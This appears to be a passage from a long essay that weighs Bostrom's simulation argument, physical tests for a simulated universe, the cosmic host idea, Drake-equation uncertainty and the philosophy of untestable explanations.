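Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, makes a more general version of this complaint. Bostrom's argument relies on good evidence about the physical limits of computation, but it also assumes that our evidence can't tell us whether we are simulated. I seem to have two physical hands, and if I knew that I did, I would know that I wasn't simulated. If I have to set this evidence aside because a simulated person would have the same experience, it is unclear why I can keep the evidence about computers, which a simulated person would also have. Birch finds no good reason to doubt one and trust the other, and therefore no good reason to believe the argument's conclusion.

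Bostrom replies that at least one of the three statements holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works. If we are, he says, the statement about people like us living in simulations is true anyway.

The second half of this reply is too quick. Suppose that simulations take so many resources that the builders' universe contains a billion real civilisations like ours and only one simulated one. We could be the simulated one, even though almost everyone like us is real. All three of Bostrom's statements could then be false, if plenty of civilisations become posthuman and want to run simulations but lack the resources. The reply does show that the argument holds if we live in the real world, which is enough to make it worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show how probable it is that we live in a simulation.

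### Looking for a grid

We might be able to detect a simulation without knowing who built it, if the builders took shortcuts that affect our physics. Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together by dividing space and time into a lattice, a regular grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) consider what we would see if our universe were an early simulation of this kind on a cubic lattice.

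On a cubic lattice, moving along a row of points is different from moving diagonally. The difference is negligible for most particles, but it grows as a particle's energy approaches a limit set by the distance between the points. The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. These reach about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), where one GeV is roughly the energy contained in the mass of a proton. From the point where the cosmic-ray spectrum cuts off, Beane and colleagues derive a limit on the lattice spacing b:

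b⁻¹ ≳ 10¹¹ GeV

Particle physicists often express a length as the inverse of an energy. In ordinary units, the points can be no more than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

Known physics also limits the energy of cosmic rays, because protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts (5 × 10¹⁰ GeV) should lose energy when they collide with the cosmic background radiation. Vidal and colleagues explain that on a lattice this limit would depend on the direction a proton travelled relative to the rows of points. If the limit varied across the sky along three perpendicular axes, the pattern would be hard to explain with current physics.

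Finding a lattice pattern wouldn't show that anybody had built the lattice, because space itself might be grainy. If astronomers find no such pattern, they will have ruled out only coarse cubic lattices of one rather crude type. Bostrom points out that human physicists already use improved lattices that avoid that type's flaw. He also thinks it would be absurdly wasteful for the builders to cover the whole observable universe with a uniform grid when they could put detail only where somebody was looking.

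### Looking for shortcuts

In 2017, Thomas Campbell and colleagues proposed experiments to test for a simulation that adds detail only when it is needed. The experiments build on the double-slit experiment, in which particles that pass through two slits gradually form a striped pattern on a screen. The stripes disappear if a detector records which slit each particle went through. According to quantum theory, the recording removes the stripes whether or not anyone reads it.

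Campbell and his colleagues reason that a computer with limited resources might work like a video game and settle the result only when the information reaches a player. An experimenter could record the particles' paths, destroy the records before anyone saw them, and then look at the screen. Quantum theory predicts no stripes. Stripes would be a sensational result, but they would also fit the old idea that consciousness affects quantum measurements, which doesn't require a simulation. If no stripes appeared, the experiment would count against simulations that respond to conscious observers in this particular way, but not against a simulation programmed to follow quantum theory.

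An ordinary computer usually has to do far more work to simulate a quantum system than one whose particles always have definite positions. Quantum theory would therefore be a strange way to save computing power, although others have suggested that it looks like one because a particle may have no definite position until somebody measures it. This feature was also known long before anyone explained it as a shortcut.

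Vidal and colleagues also describe searches for glitches, such as a slow drift in the constants of nature or a brief failure of energy conservation, but an unknown natural process could cause either. Bostrom is very sceptical of people who say they have noticed glitches in daily life, because we should expect hallucinations, mistakes and fraud whether or not we are simulated. Builders could also correct an error and edit the memories of anyone who noticed it.

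A message from the builders would be much better evidence. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you and announcing that you live in a simulation. In 2006 Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee proposed that a creator could have written a message in the cosmic background radiation, but Michael Hippke rebutted the idea in 2020. Finding no message would be evidence only against builders who want us to find them.

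### The planetarium hypothesis

The builders might instead live in our own universe. In 2001, the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed the planetarium hypothesis as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox. He suggested that a civilisation with the power of a whole galaxy has made the sky look empty.

Baxter assumes the builders obey the same physics as us, so he could estimate what they could simulate. He calculated that a galactic civilisation could perfectly simulate a world the size of the one we occupy now. But if humans spread across about 100 light-years and stayed in touch, a perfect simulation would be beyond any conceivable machine. The hypothesis therefore becomes harder to maintain as we explore. If the resources needed are proportional to volume, simulating a region ten times as wide takes 1,000 times as much.

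New instruments also make deception harder. In 2017, detectors on Earth recorded gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, and a space telescope detected a flash of gamma rays from the same event less than two seconds later. Anyone faking the event would have had to fake both signals and make them agree.

However, Baxter's limit applies only to a perfect planetarium. A less elaborate one would only need to fool our instruments. The builders could send us fake radio reports from the Voyager probes instead of building a fake outer Solar System for them to explore. They could also prevent us from travelling far. The limit doesn't apply to builders outside our universe, whose physics might be quite different from ours.

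### Is a simulation too expensive?

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza used the link between information and energy to estimate what it would take to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth at low resolution. He concluded that even the low-resolution Earth would be impossible to simulate in a universe with the same physics as ours, but accepted that it might be possible in one with very different physics.

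Bostrom's ancestor simulations are supposed to run in a universe like ours, so Vazza's conclusion would be a serious problem for them if it covered every kind of simulation. But Kipping had already noted that our laws of physics might hold only inside the simulation. Bostrom adds that a simulation doesn't need to be comprehensive and only has to seem real to the people inside it. This answers Vazza's estimates for the whole universe and the full Earth better than it answers his low-resolution case, which already leaves a lot out.

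Whether the builders could be detected depends on how much they have to compute. If each of the 10³⁶ operations in Bostrom's higher estimate erased one bit at room temperature, the total heat produced would be at least about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules, according to Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum heat from erasing a bit. Humanity now uses that much energy in less than three minutes. But this figure covers little more than the simulated brains, and the builders would also have to simulate a convincing world for them.

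The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that a simulation could save computing power by leaving out details until someone looks at them. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) summarise her objections in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*. Small details can have large effects, as they do in the weather, so a simulation that ignores them may soon go wrong. Climate scientists can leave some out because they can check their approximations against observations of the real climate. The builders would also need a program that could recognise conscious beings, predict where they were about to look and fill in the details without contradicting anything they had already seen. Nobody has explained how such a program would work.

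Bostrom replies that superintelligent builders could read simulated people's intentions from their brains, repair inconsistencies, edit memories or restart from an earlier point. Assuming these abilities is less arbitrary than most explanations for why aliens are hidden, because anyone who ran the computer would have access to everything on it. But the abilities also mean that no inconsistency could count against the hypothesis. Hossenfelder's objection is a reason to give the hypothesis a lower prior probability, but it doesn't provide an observation that refutes it.

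In 2017, Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that a standard method for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers becomes impractically slow for certain systems. Some journalists reported this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. As Bostrom points out, however, the builders could avoid the slowdown by using quantum computers, or by faking the results of our measurements without computing the underlying physics.

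### Is a simulation logically impossible?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible", whatever computers the builders have. Their argument has four main steps:

1. A complete theory of physics that worked like a computer program would consist of a finite set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving results from them.
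2. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. A complete theory must therefore include truths that no algorithm can reach.
4. Every simulation runs an algorithm, so no simulation can reproduce our universe.

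In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) replies that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about their consequences. His example is the Game of Life, in which each square on a grid is either alive or dead, and a simple rule about its neighbours decides its state at the next step. People have built patterns in this game that can carry out any computation, so no general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will eventually settle down. A laptop can still run the game one step at a time.

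Redden is right about this. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to show that getting from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem. They cite real results about undecidable questions in physics, such as the proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But that proof concerns infinitely large materials, and a simulator would only need to handle finite ones. They also appeal to the disputed idea that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer could.

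If physicists found a process that solved problems no ordinary computer can solve, they would have good evidence that our universe isn't simulated on an ordinary computer. But the builders' universe might allow more powerful computers. And a simulation that only had to convince us wouldn't need to reproduce every truth about black holes, because we will never check most of them.

In 2024 the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found that if the laws of physics can be computed, a universe could mathematically contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer. We could then be in a simulation that we are running. His proof relies on a theorem from the theory of computation by Stephen Kleene, which shows that a program can be written to work with a complete copy of its own instructions. The result challenges the idea that simulations must form a hierarchy,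 with a real world at the top and weaker computers at each level below. However, it assumes unlimited memory and time, so it doesn't show that anyone could build such a computer.

Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can work out what an arbitrary program does from its instructions alone. Even someone outside our universe who could read the builders' software might therefore be unable to tell that it was simulating us.

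### A simulation without flaws

All the physical tests are searches for imperfections in a simulation. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we could in principle find evidence of an imperfect simulation, but could never test whether we live in a perfect one. A perfect simulation would give us exactly the experiences we would have had without it. Any experiment meant to show that we are not simulated would have the same result in a perfect simulation, so its Bayes factor would be 1.

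Bostrom thinks we could still find indirect evidence by learning whether the other two statements in his argument are true. Suppose we treat the three statements as exclusive and give each a probability of one third. Suppose we then get close to posthuman technology without meeting any serious danger. If this is half as probable when almost all civilisations die out before reaching that technology as it is under either of the other two statements, the probability that we are in a simulation rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

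This assumes that our progress is just as probable inside a simulation as it would be if posthuman civilisations weren't interested in running any. In the same FAQ, Bostrom suggests that builders might save computing power by ending simulated civilisations, or holding them back, before they can run simulations of their own. If that also makes our safe progress half as probable inside a simulation, the probability of a simulation falls to 25 per cent. So the same observation can support the hypothesis or count against it, depending on what we assume about the builders.

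The philosopher Preston Greene has warned that looking for direct evidence could be dangerous. If the builders want to know how real civilisations develop, a simulation is no longer useful once its inhabitants discover the truth, and the builders might switch it off. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that would settle the question, though he doubts that anyone could design one. If Greene is right about the builders' motives, there is also a selection effect, because civilisations that found clear evidence would not last long afterwards.

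### Would a friendly simulator have helped us?

*Does the universe contain a friendly artificial superintelligence?* argues that no such system exists because nobody has made us omnipotent, and it uses a similar argument against the simulation hypothesis. Any civilisation able to run ancestor simulations could also build a friendly superintelligence. If somebody asked that system for omnipotence, it could grant the request with the fewest resources by creating a simulated universe in which a copy of that person was omnipotent. The system would switch off any simulation in which a request had gone unanswered. Every simulation would therefore end up with only omnipotent inhabitants, and since we aren't omnipotent, we can't be in one.

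One objection to the author's earlier argument is that friendly aliens might be too far away to have reached us. This objection doesn't apply to a simulation, because whoever runs it can change anything in it at any time. The fact that people break their legs is therefore excellent evidence that our universe is not controlled by a superintelligence that prevents all harm.

They are much weaker evidence that we aren't simulated. A commenter on the post pointed out that a civilisation with enough computing power for ancestor simulations might still not know how to build a superintelligence. Fear or ethical objections might also stop it from building one, or it might build an unfriendly one. The post's story is also inconsistent, because a system that allows no harm to anyone could hardly switch off universes full of people unless it first moved them elsewhere. Even if every simulation ends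 in universal omnipotence, ours might be at an early stage.

Suppose we start with a 20 per cent probability that we are simulated, and think that 30 per cent of simulations have a superintelligence that would have made us omnipotent by now. Finding that we are not omnipotent lowers the probability of a simulation to

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.15

To reach the author's conclusion, the 30 per cent would have to be 100.

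The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether we can assume anything in advance about what the people running a simulation want, or even that such people exist, since the computer might have formed by chance. He argues that most programs that produced experiences would produce poor and chaotic ones, so our rich and coherent experiences suggest that we are not in a simulation.

His argument works only if we should treat the possible programs as roughly equally likely. If people choose which programs to run, they may ignore almost all the chaotic ones. Ancestor simulations would have to be coherent to recreate anybody's history. Coherent experience is therefore good evidence against simulations that arise by chance, but not against the ancestor simulations Bostrom describes.

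## Arguments that such systems probably exist somewhere

Some people believe that superintelligences exist, without claiming to have observed any, because they accept theories that imply it and that are supported by other evidence. Cosmologists are confident for a similar reason that there are galaxies beyond our particle horizon. Nobody has observed one, but the universe looks much the same in every direction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the galaxies ended exactly at the limit of our view.

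Such a theory sets a minimum for the probability of the claim:

P(claim) ≥ P(theory) × P(claim | theory)

If a theory about the size of the universe is 80 per cent likely to be true, and its truth would make it 95 per cent likely that a superintelligence exists somewhere, then the probability that one exists is at least 76 per cent. The evidence for the theory might come from astronomers' measurements of the curvature of space, even if they weren't searching for other civilisations.

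### Routes to a cosmic host

Bostrom argues in this way for his cosmic host, the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways for it to do so:

- **Simulators.** If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it.
- **A very large universe.** If space is flat or open, has much the same contents everywhere and doesn't wrap round on itself, it is infinite, and Bostrom concludes that it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. A finite but immense universe would probably contain many.
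- **A multiverse.** Some theories of the early universe imply a vast or infinite number of other universes, and string theory seems to allow many different kinds.
- **Deities.** A powerful god would fit the definition of a host.

He adds that we might create a host ourselves by building a superintelligence. A host is therefore more probable than a superintelligence that another civilisation has already built, because a host could also be a god or a system we build.

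If the first three routes were independent and each had a 40 per cent chance of leading to a host, the chance that at least one did would be 78 per cent. However, all three depend on superintelligence being possible to build. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it isn't, no number of extra universes can raise the overall chance above 80 per cent.

Bostrom is less sure what to make of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Many branches would contain advanced civilisations, but those branches might have so little weight that they should hardly affect our decisions.

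### Are we alone in the observable universe?

None of this makes a superintelligence likely in the observable universe, where Bostrom thinks other civilisations are far from certain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a reason for similar caution. People often multiply single best guesses for each factor in the Drake equation, which can make an empty Galaxy look almost impossible.

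Lumina, a software company that rebuilt the paper's model, repeats the paper's simplest example. If the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and the best guess for each is 0.1, then the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should therefore have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each factor can instead be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, its average is still 0.1 and the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the probability that there are none rises to 21 per cent. A few low factors can make the product tiny, while rare cases with thousands of civilisations keep the average high. About half of all combinations give an expected number below nine.

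For the Drake equation, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from a range that represents scientists' uncertainty, then multiplies the values. Most of the ranges treat every order of magnitude as equally likely. The fraction of living planets that develop intelligence runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1, and the time for which a civilisation stays detectable runs from 100 years to 10 billion years. The average result is 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. Sandberg and his colleagues used this method to calculate the chances of being alone mentioned earlier, 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. An empty sky would then be unsurprising, and there would be no need to suppose that aliens hide.

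These figures don't account for our failure to find anyone. When Sandberg and his colleagues included it, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rose to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on what they assumed we would have noticed. Lumina got a substantially different result for the case that produced the 99.6 per cent figure.

The main objection concerns the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. The middle half of the distribution for the average number of times life begins on such a planet runs from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, so in most draws life begins either on nearly every habitable planet or on almost none. Lumina considers this range implausibly wide. Its version of the model gives a 17 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy if life begins on 16 per cent of habitable planets. That chance is still substantial, but if life were so common, we would be very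 unlikely to be alone among all the galaxies we can see. The 38 per cent figure therefore depends much more on the disputed range than the 52 per cent figure does.

Life appeared early in the Earth's history, which some people take as evidence that it begins easily. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) finds that an early start is also consistent with life being rare. Totani (2019), in *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe*, puts the chance of such an early start at about 0.1 if life had been equally likely to begin at any time up to now. The early start can therefore multiply the odds that life begins easily by about ten at most. It may be weaker evidence than that, because a late start might have left too little time for intelligent beings to evolve before the Sun made the Earth too hot.

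The rarity of life's origin might also matter less than it seems to. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that if life can travel between stars, a single origin could seed billions of planets, and that we are likely to live in a universe where this happens because such universes contain far more civilisations. That inference requires the self-indication assumption (SIA) or something like it. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) instead suggests treating the chances of successive steps towards a civilisation as positively correlated, which would make both very crowded and very empty universes more probable.

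Lumina calculates that finding microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would reduce the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 48.5 per cent, in its version of the original model, to 6.6 per cent. The microbes would need to have originated independently of life on Earth, because otherwise we would learn little from them about how often life begins.

### How small could the chance be?

In a 2014 book, the physicist Max Tegmark gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude for the chance that a planet produces intelligent life. Light has had time to reach us from about 10²¹ rocky planets, so we can expect to find intelligent life on them only if that chance is above about 10⁻²¹. If the scale runs from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, only 21 of its 100 orders of magnitude are high enough, which gives a 21 per cent probability that intelligent life exists on these planets.

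Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that this prior has no clear lower limit. If it extended low enough, nobody who used it could ever accept evidence of aliens, because fraud or hallucination would always be more probable.

Lacki starts instead from the number of conditions a planet must meet to produce intelligence. If there are ten independent conditions and each has an even chance of being met, about one planet in 1,000 produces intelligence. If there are 100, about one in 10³⁰ does. We don't know the number of conditions even to an order of magnitude, so Lacki spreads the prior roughly evenly over its possible orders of magnitude. If P is the chance that a planet produces intelligence, this prior is uniform in ln(1 − ln P). The table compares the probability that we are not alone under the two priors.

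| Smallest chance per planet allowed | Tegmark's prior | Lacki's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 21% | 72% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in a number with a billion zeros | 0.000002% | 18% |

Lacki's main estimate, which uses a lower limit based on the number of possible genome sequences, is also 18 per cent. Other assumptions give between 1.4 and 47 per cent. Lacki's prior is much less sensitive to the lower limit than Tegmark's, but both answers depend mostly on the choice of prior.

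### Somewhere, but not here

Even if we are alone in the observable universe, there may be many superintelligences beyond it. According to the theory of cosmic inflation, the early universe briefly expanded at an enormous rate. To make the observable universe as uniform as it is, inflation had to stretch distances by a factor of at least about e⁶⁰. Totani thinks it would be an odd coincidence if inflation had stopped just then. If it lasted twice as long, the region it produced has about 10⁷⁸ times the volume of the observable universe and contains about 10¹⁰⁰ stars, compared with the 10²² we could observe.

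Totani uses this to explain how life could have begun by chance. RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, probably needs a chain of at least 40 units before it can copy itself. Each extra unit makes a chain rarer and multiplies the number of possible sequences by four. If chains grew only by random additions, we would need about 10³⁹ stars to expect one working chain of 40 units. That is far more than the observable universe contains, but far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰. The other inputs are uncertain by perhaps ten orders of magnitude in total, which is small compared with the 61 orders of magnitude between 10³⁹ and 10¹⁰⁰. Finding life with a separate origin from ours would suggest that RNA can form much faster than Totani assumes.

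In the cosmological model of eternal inflation, inflation always continues somewhere and produces infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe. Each region has only a finite number of possible histories, so every history that the laws of physics allow happens infinitely many times. Totani considers eternal inflation theoretically likely but hard to confirm by observation.

If one rocky planet in 10³⁰ produces a superintelligence, the same chance as in Lacki's case with 100 conditions, the expected number of superintelligences in the observable universe is 10²¹/10³⁰, or one billionth. The next table compares this case with a higher and a lower chance, assuming one suitable planet for every ten stars.

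| Chance per planet | Expected number in the observable universe | Expected number among 10¹⁰⁰ stars | Number in an infinite universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10⁸⁹ | Infinite |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁶⁹ | Infinite |
| 1 in 10¹²⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 10⁻²¹ | Infinite |

In the middle row, the nearest superintelligence would probably be about 1,000 times as far away as our particle horizon, or roughly 46 trillion light-years. The last column assumes that space looks much the same everywhere and that each planet's chance of producing a superintelligence is above zero and independent of what happens elsewhere. If superintelligence is physically impossible, even an infinite number of planets won't produce one.

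The claim that a superintelligence exists somewhere needs different evidence from the claim that one affects what we see. Suppose new measurements raise the probability that the universe is infinite from 50 to 99 per cent. If each planet has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing a superintelligence, the probability that one exists somewhere rises to at least 99 per cent, but the probability that one exists in the observable universe stays at one in a billion. An infinite universe therefore would not make it more likely that a superintelligence had sent us a strange signal.

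*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a religious response to Bostrom, argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This objection would be good if the main obstacles to superhuman intelligence were still ahead of us. But if our planet has already met nearly all of the 100 conditions, our prospects could be excellent even with nobody else within reach. In an infinite universe, superhuman intelligence would almost certainly exist already, though possibly too far away ever to help us.

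### Should we build AI to please the host?

Bostrom thinks a host could influence us even if it can't physically reach us. Suppose a distant superintelligence can predict how civilisations like ours behave, and we care about the beings under its control. It could treat them better if it predicts that we will cooperate. If we work out that it might do this, we have a reason to cooperate, even though no signal passes between us.

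Many superintelligences that reason in this way might settle on shared rules, which Bostrom calls cosmic norms. He thinks we would have moral as well as self-interested reasons to respect them. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it.

He concludes that we should build AI that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that greatly increase the chance that we never will.

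The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* identifies five successive assumptions behind this argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense, some of them must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent.

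Discovering the cosmic host's norms may be the hardest part, because we can't ask its members what they want. Bostrom accepts that we often don't know what the norms require, but expects a superintelligence to be better at working them out. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that reasoning alone may not settle even whether the host exists, and that we may need evidence from searches for extraterrestrials. There may also be no norms to discover, if advanced civilisations have not reached any agreement or don't care what happens elsewhere.

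Different hosts might also want opposite things. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that did not turn out as their makers intended and ended up with the same goal. Such a host might prefer our AI to go wrong in the same way. If these failures instead produce AIs that have competing goals and seek a lot of resources, the host might prefer us to keep our AI under control.

If there is a 1 per cent chance that one host will reward us for building superintelligence quickly, and a 1 per cent chance that another will punish us equally for it, the two cancel out. If the first chance were 1.1 per cent, we would have a reason to hurry, but we have no evidence that could reveal such a small difference. If the universe is infinite and everything possible happens somewhere, there are infinitely many superintelligences on each side. We would still need to know which side has more influence,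 and we can't learn that from the argument that they exist.

The forum post suggests norms that cooperative, reflective minds might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters, prioritising the prevention of extreme suffering, cooperating with others whose choices are linked to theirs, and avoiding irreversible harm. Most of this would be good advice for an AI even if nobody else existed. The host would make a practical difference if it wanted something we would otherwise reject, such as accepting more danger to avoid a delay, but we would first need to know that it wanted this.

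## How to judge an explanation that cannot be tested

A superintelligence beyond our horizon, a perfect simulation and a watcher that hides well enough would each fit anything we observe. Philosophers of science disagree about what to do with such claims. Physicists have had much the same argument about other universes, which is a useful precedent because it produced at least one actual number.

### Refutation and its limits

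Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must be refutable. The physicist Lee Smolin makes the practical case for this rule in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*. No number of successful predictions can prove a theory true, but one failed prediction can show that part of it is false. Experts who disagree about a refutable theory can therefore settle the matter with evidence they share, but they may disagree for ever about a theory that can't be refuted. Smolin thinks this gives scientists an ethical duty to look for refutable theories.

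He also warns against "one way predictions", where finding X would confirm a theory but not finding X would leave it unharmed, because the theory has many versions and most don't predict X. An example is the claim that a Dyson sphere would prove that superintelligences exist but that its absence means nothing. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out, since the absence must count against the claim, even if only a little.

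Popper's rule is hard to apply because, as Duhem pointed out, a theory needs added premises to make a prediction. A failed prediction shows that the theory or one of those premises is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and astronomers blamed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another unseen planet, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, uses these cases to argue that a single result rarely decides whether a theory is kept or abandoned. Few physicists gave up relativity when the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, and the cause turned out to be faulty equipment.

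Adding a premise to protect a theory is not wrong in itself. Neptune began as such a premise, and astronomers could calculate where to point a telescope to look for it. Nobody has calculated where to look for a hidden superintelligence.

### When patching becomes a bad sign

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science around this difference. In a 1970 essay, he argued that we should judge a whole research programme over time instead of a single theory at one moment. A programme has a hard core of ideas its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they are willing to change.

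Imre Lakatos told a story about a planet that strays from its predicted path. A physicist proposes that a second planet is pulling on it, but a new telescope finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet. When a satellite finds no cloud, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments. The physicist never has to give up Newton's theory, but each new explanation could still have led to a discovery because it gave scientists something to look for next.

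Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. By this standard, the idea that superintelligences are common but hidden is degenerating. Its supporters have explained the lack of waste heat, signals and probes, but none of these explanations has led to a discovery.

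He didn't think people must abandon a degenerating programme at once, because some recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the weights of all atoms are multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5 times that of hydrogen, was evidence against his idea for a century. Scientists then learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. People who believe hidden superintelligences exist may keep working in the hope of a similar recovery, provided they admit how the programme has done so far.

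### What makes an explanation good

Another approach is to ask which explanation is best, whether or not a decisive test exists. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. In Carroll's example, someone who falls ill for no obvious reason concludes that they probably ate spoiled food. Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He gave no formula for combining them, so two careful people can rank the same theories differently. Lane's case for taking UFO sightings seriously depends on such a judgement.

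In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary, which means that changing its details would ruin it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter has to return to the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. The tilt also explains how high the Sun climbs at each latitude and why Australia has summer in December, so an explanation with a different tilt would get those facts wrong.

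The Greeks could have refuted their myth that Demeter's sadness causes winter by visiting Australia, where the seasons are reversed. But they could also have repaired it by saying that Demeter drives the warmth to the other side of the world. Deutsch considers the myth a bad explanation from the start because it was so easy to repair. "The superintelligence is shy" has the same fault, since "bored", "asleep" or "bound by a treaty" would explain the lack of evidence equally well.

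Bayesians compare explanations by their prior probabilities and likelihoods. Carroll shows why priors matter by comparing Einstein's general relativity with a version in which gravity starts to repel in the year 2100. All existing evidence fits both theories, and an experiment could refute either, but every sensible scientist would consider the second far less probable. Popper's falsifiability rule can't explain that preference, while Bayesians can explain it by giving the second theory a lower prior. But they have to defend their priors, which are largely guesswork for alien superintelligence.

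### Degrees of testability

Carroll thinks Popper's rule combines two good demands. A theory should say something definite, and we should judge it by how well it accounts for what we observe. He distinguishes five levels of testability. The right-hand column of the table applies them to superintelligence.

| Level | Carroll's example | A claim about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No imaginable result could conflict with it | Freud's theories, as Popper saw them | A superintelligence is responsible for whatever happens |
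| We can imagine a test but could never do it | Regions beyond our cosmic horizon | One exists beyond our event horizon |
| Physics allows a test, but it is hopelessly impractical | A theory that needs a particle accelerator the size of a galaxy | A dormant one is buried on a planet somewhere in the Galaxy |
| We can test some versions but not all | Dark energy that changes very slowly | Some galaxies are full of Dyson spheres |
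| A test we can do would settle it | Large masses bend light | Every star in the Milky Way has a Dyson sphere |

Carroll draws the important boundary between the first row and the rest. A claim in the first row doesn't describe the world, so it can't be true in a useful sense. Claims in the other rows might be true, however hard it is to find out.

### The dispute about the multiverse

In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argue that a theory isn't scientific unless its supporters can say what evidence would make them abandon it. They object to physicists who think a theory can be so elegant that it needs no test. Elegance has misled people before, as when experiments refuted a beautifully simple theory that would have unified three of the four fundamental forces. They also fear that if physicists excuse themselves from testing, pseudoscientists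 will claim the same exemption.

Critics object mainly that the multiverse could explain any observation. If every combination of physical constants occurs in some universe, the one we measure must occur too. Some versions could be proved wrong. One proposed by Leonard Susskind makes a prediction about the curvature of space, but disproving that version would not rule out the others.

Carroll replies that there may be a multiverse whether we like it or not, and that this matters for ordinary physics. Some physicists are looking for a formula that fixes the energy of empty space, but no such formula exists if that energy varies from one universe to another. He also points out that some multiverse models can be tested. If bubble-like universes form often enough, ours should have collided with others, and the collisions should have left circular marks in the cosmic background radiation. Astronomers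 have looked for such marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often bubbles form.

*Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) says that the multiverse is a prediction of other theories, rather than a theory itself, and that experiments could refute those theories. This is a good defence if we have independent reasons to believe them. Ellis and Silk doubt that we do, because the multiverse explanation relies on string theory, which nobody has verified.

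Observations can also count against a theory in which every possible observation occurs somewhere. Bostrom discussed how in a 2002 paper whose abstract appears in the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*. He proposed using a rule such as the self-sampling assumption, under which we ask what share of observers would see what we see. A theory loses support if that share is tiny.

### A number that could have been wrong

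The best case for the multiverse comes from the cosmological constant, which represents the energy of empty space and makes the universe expand faster. Estimates from quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the observed value. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the constant could be in a universe with observers. If it is too large, space expands so fast that gravity can't pull matter together into galaxies.

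The limit is roughly the density of matter at the time when the first galaxies formed. If they formed at a redshift of 5, the universe was then a sixth of its present size and matter was 6³ times as dense:

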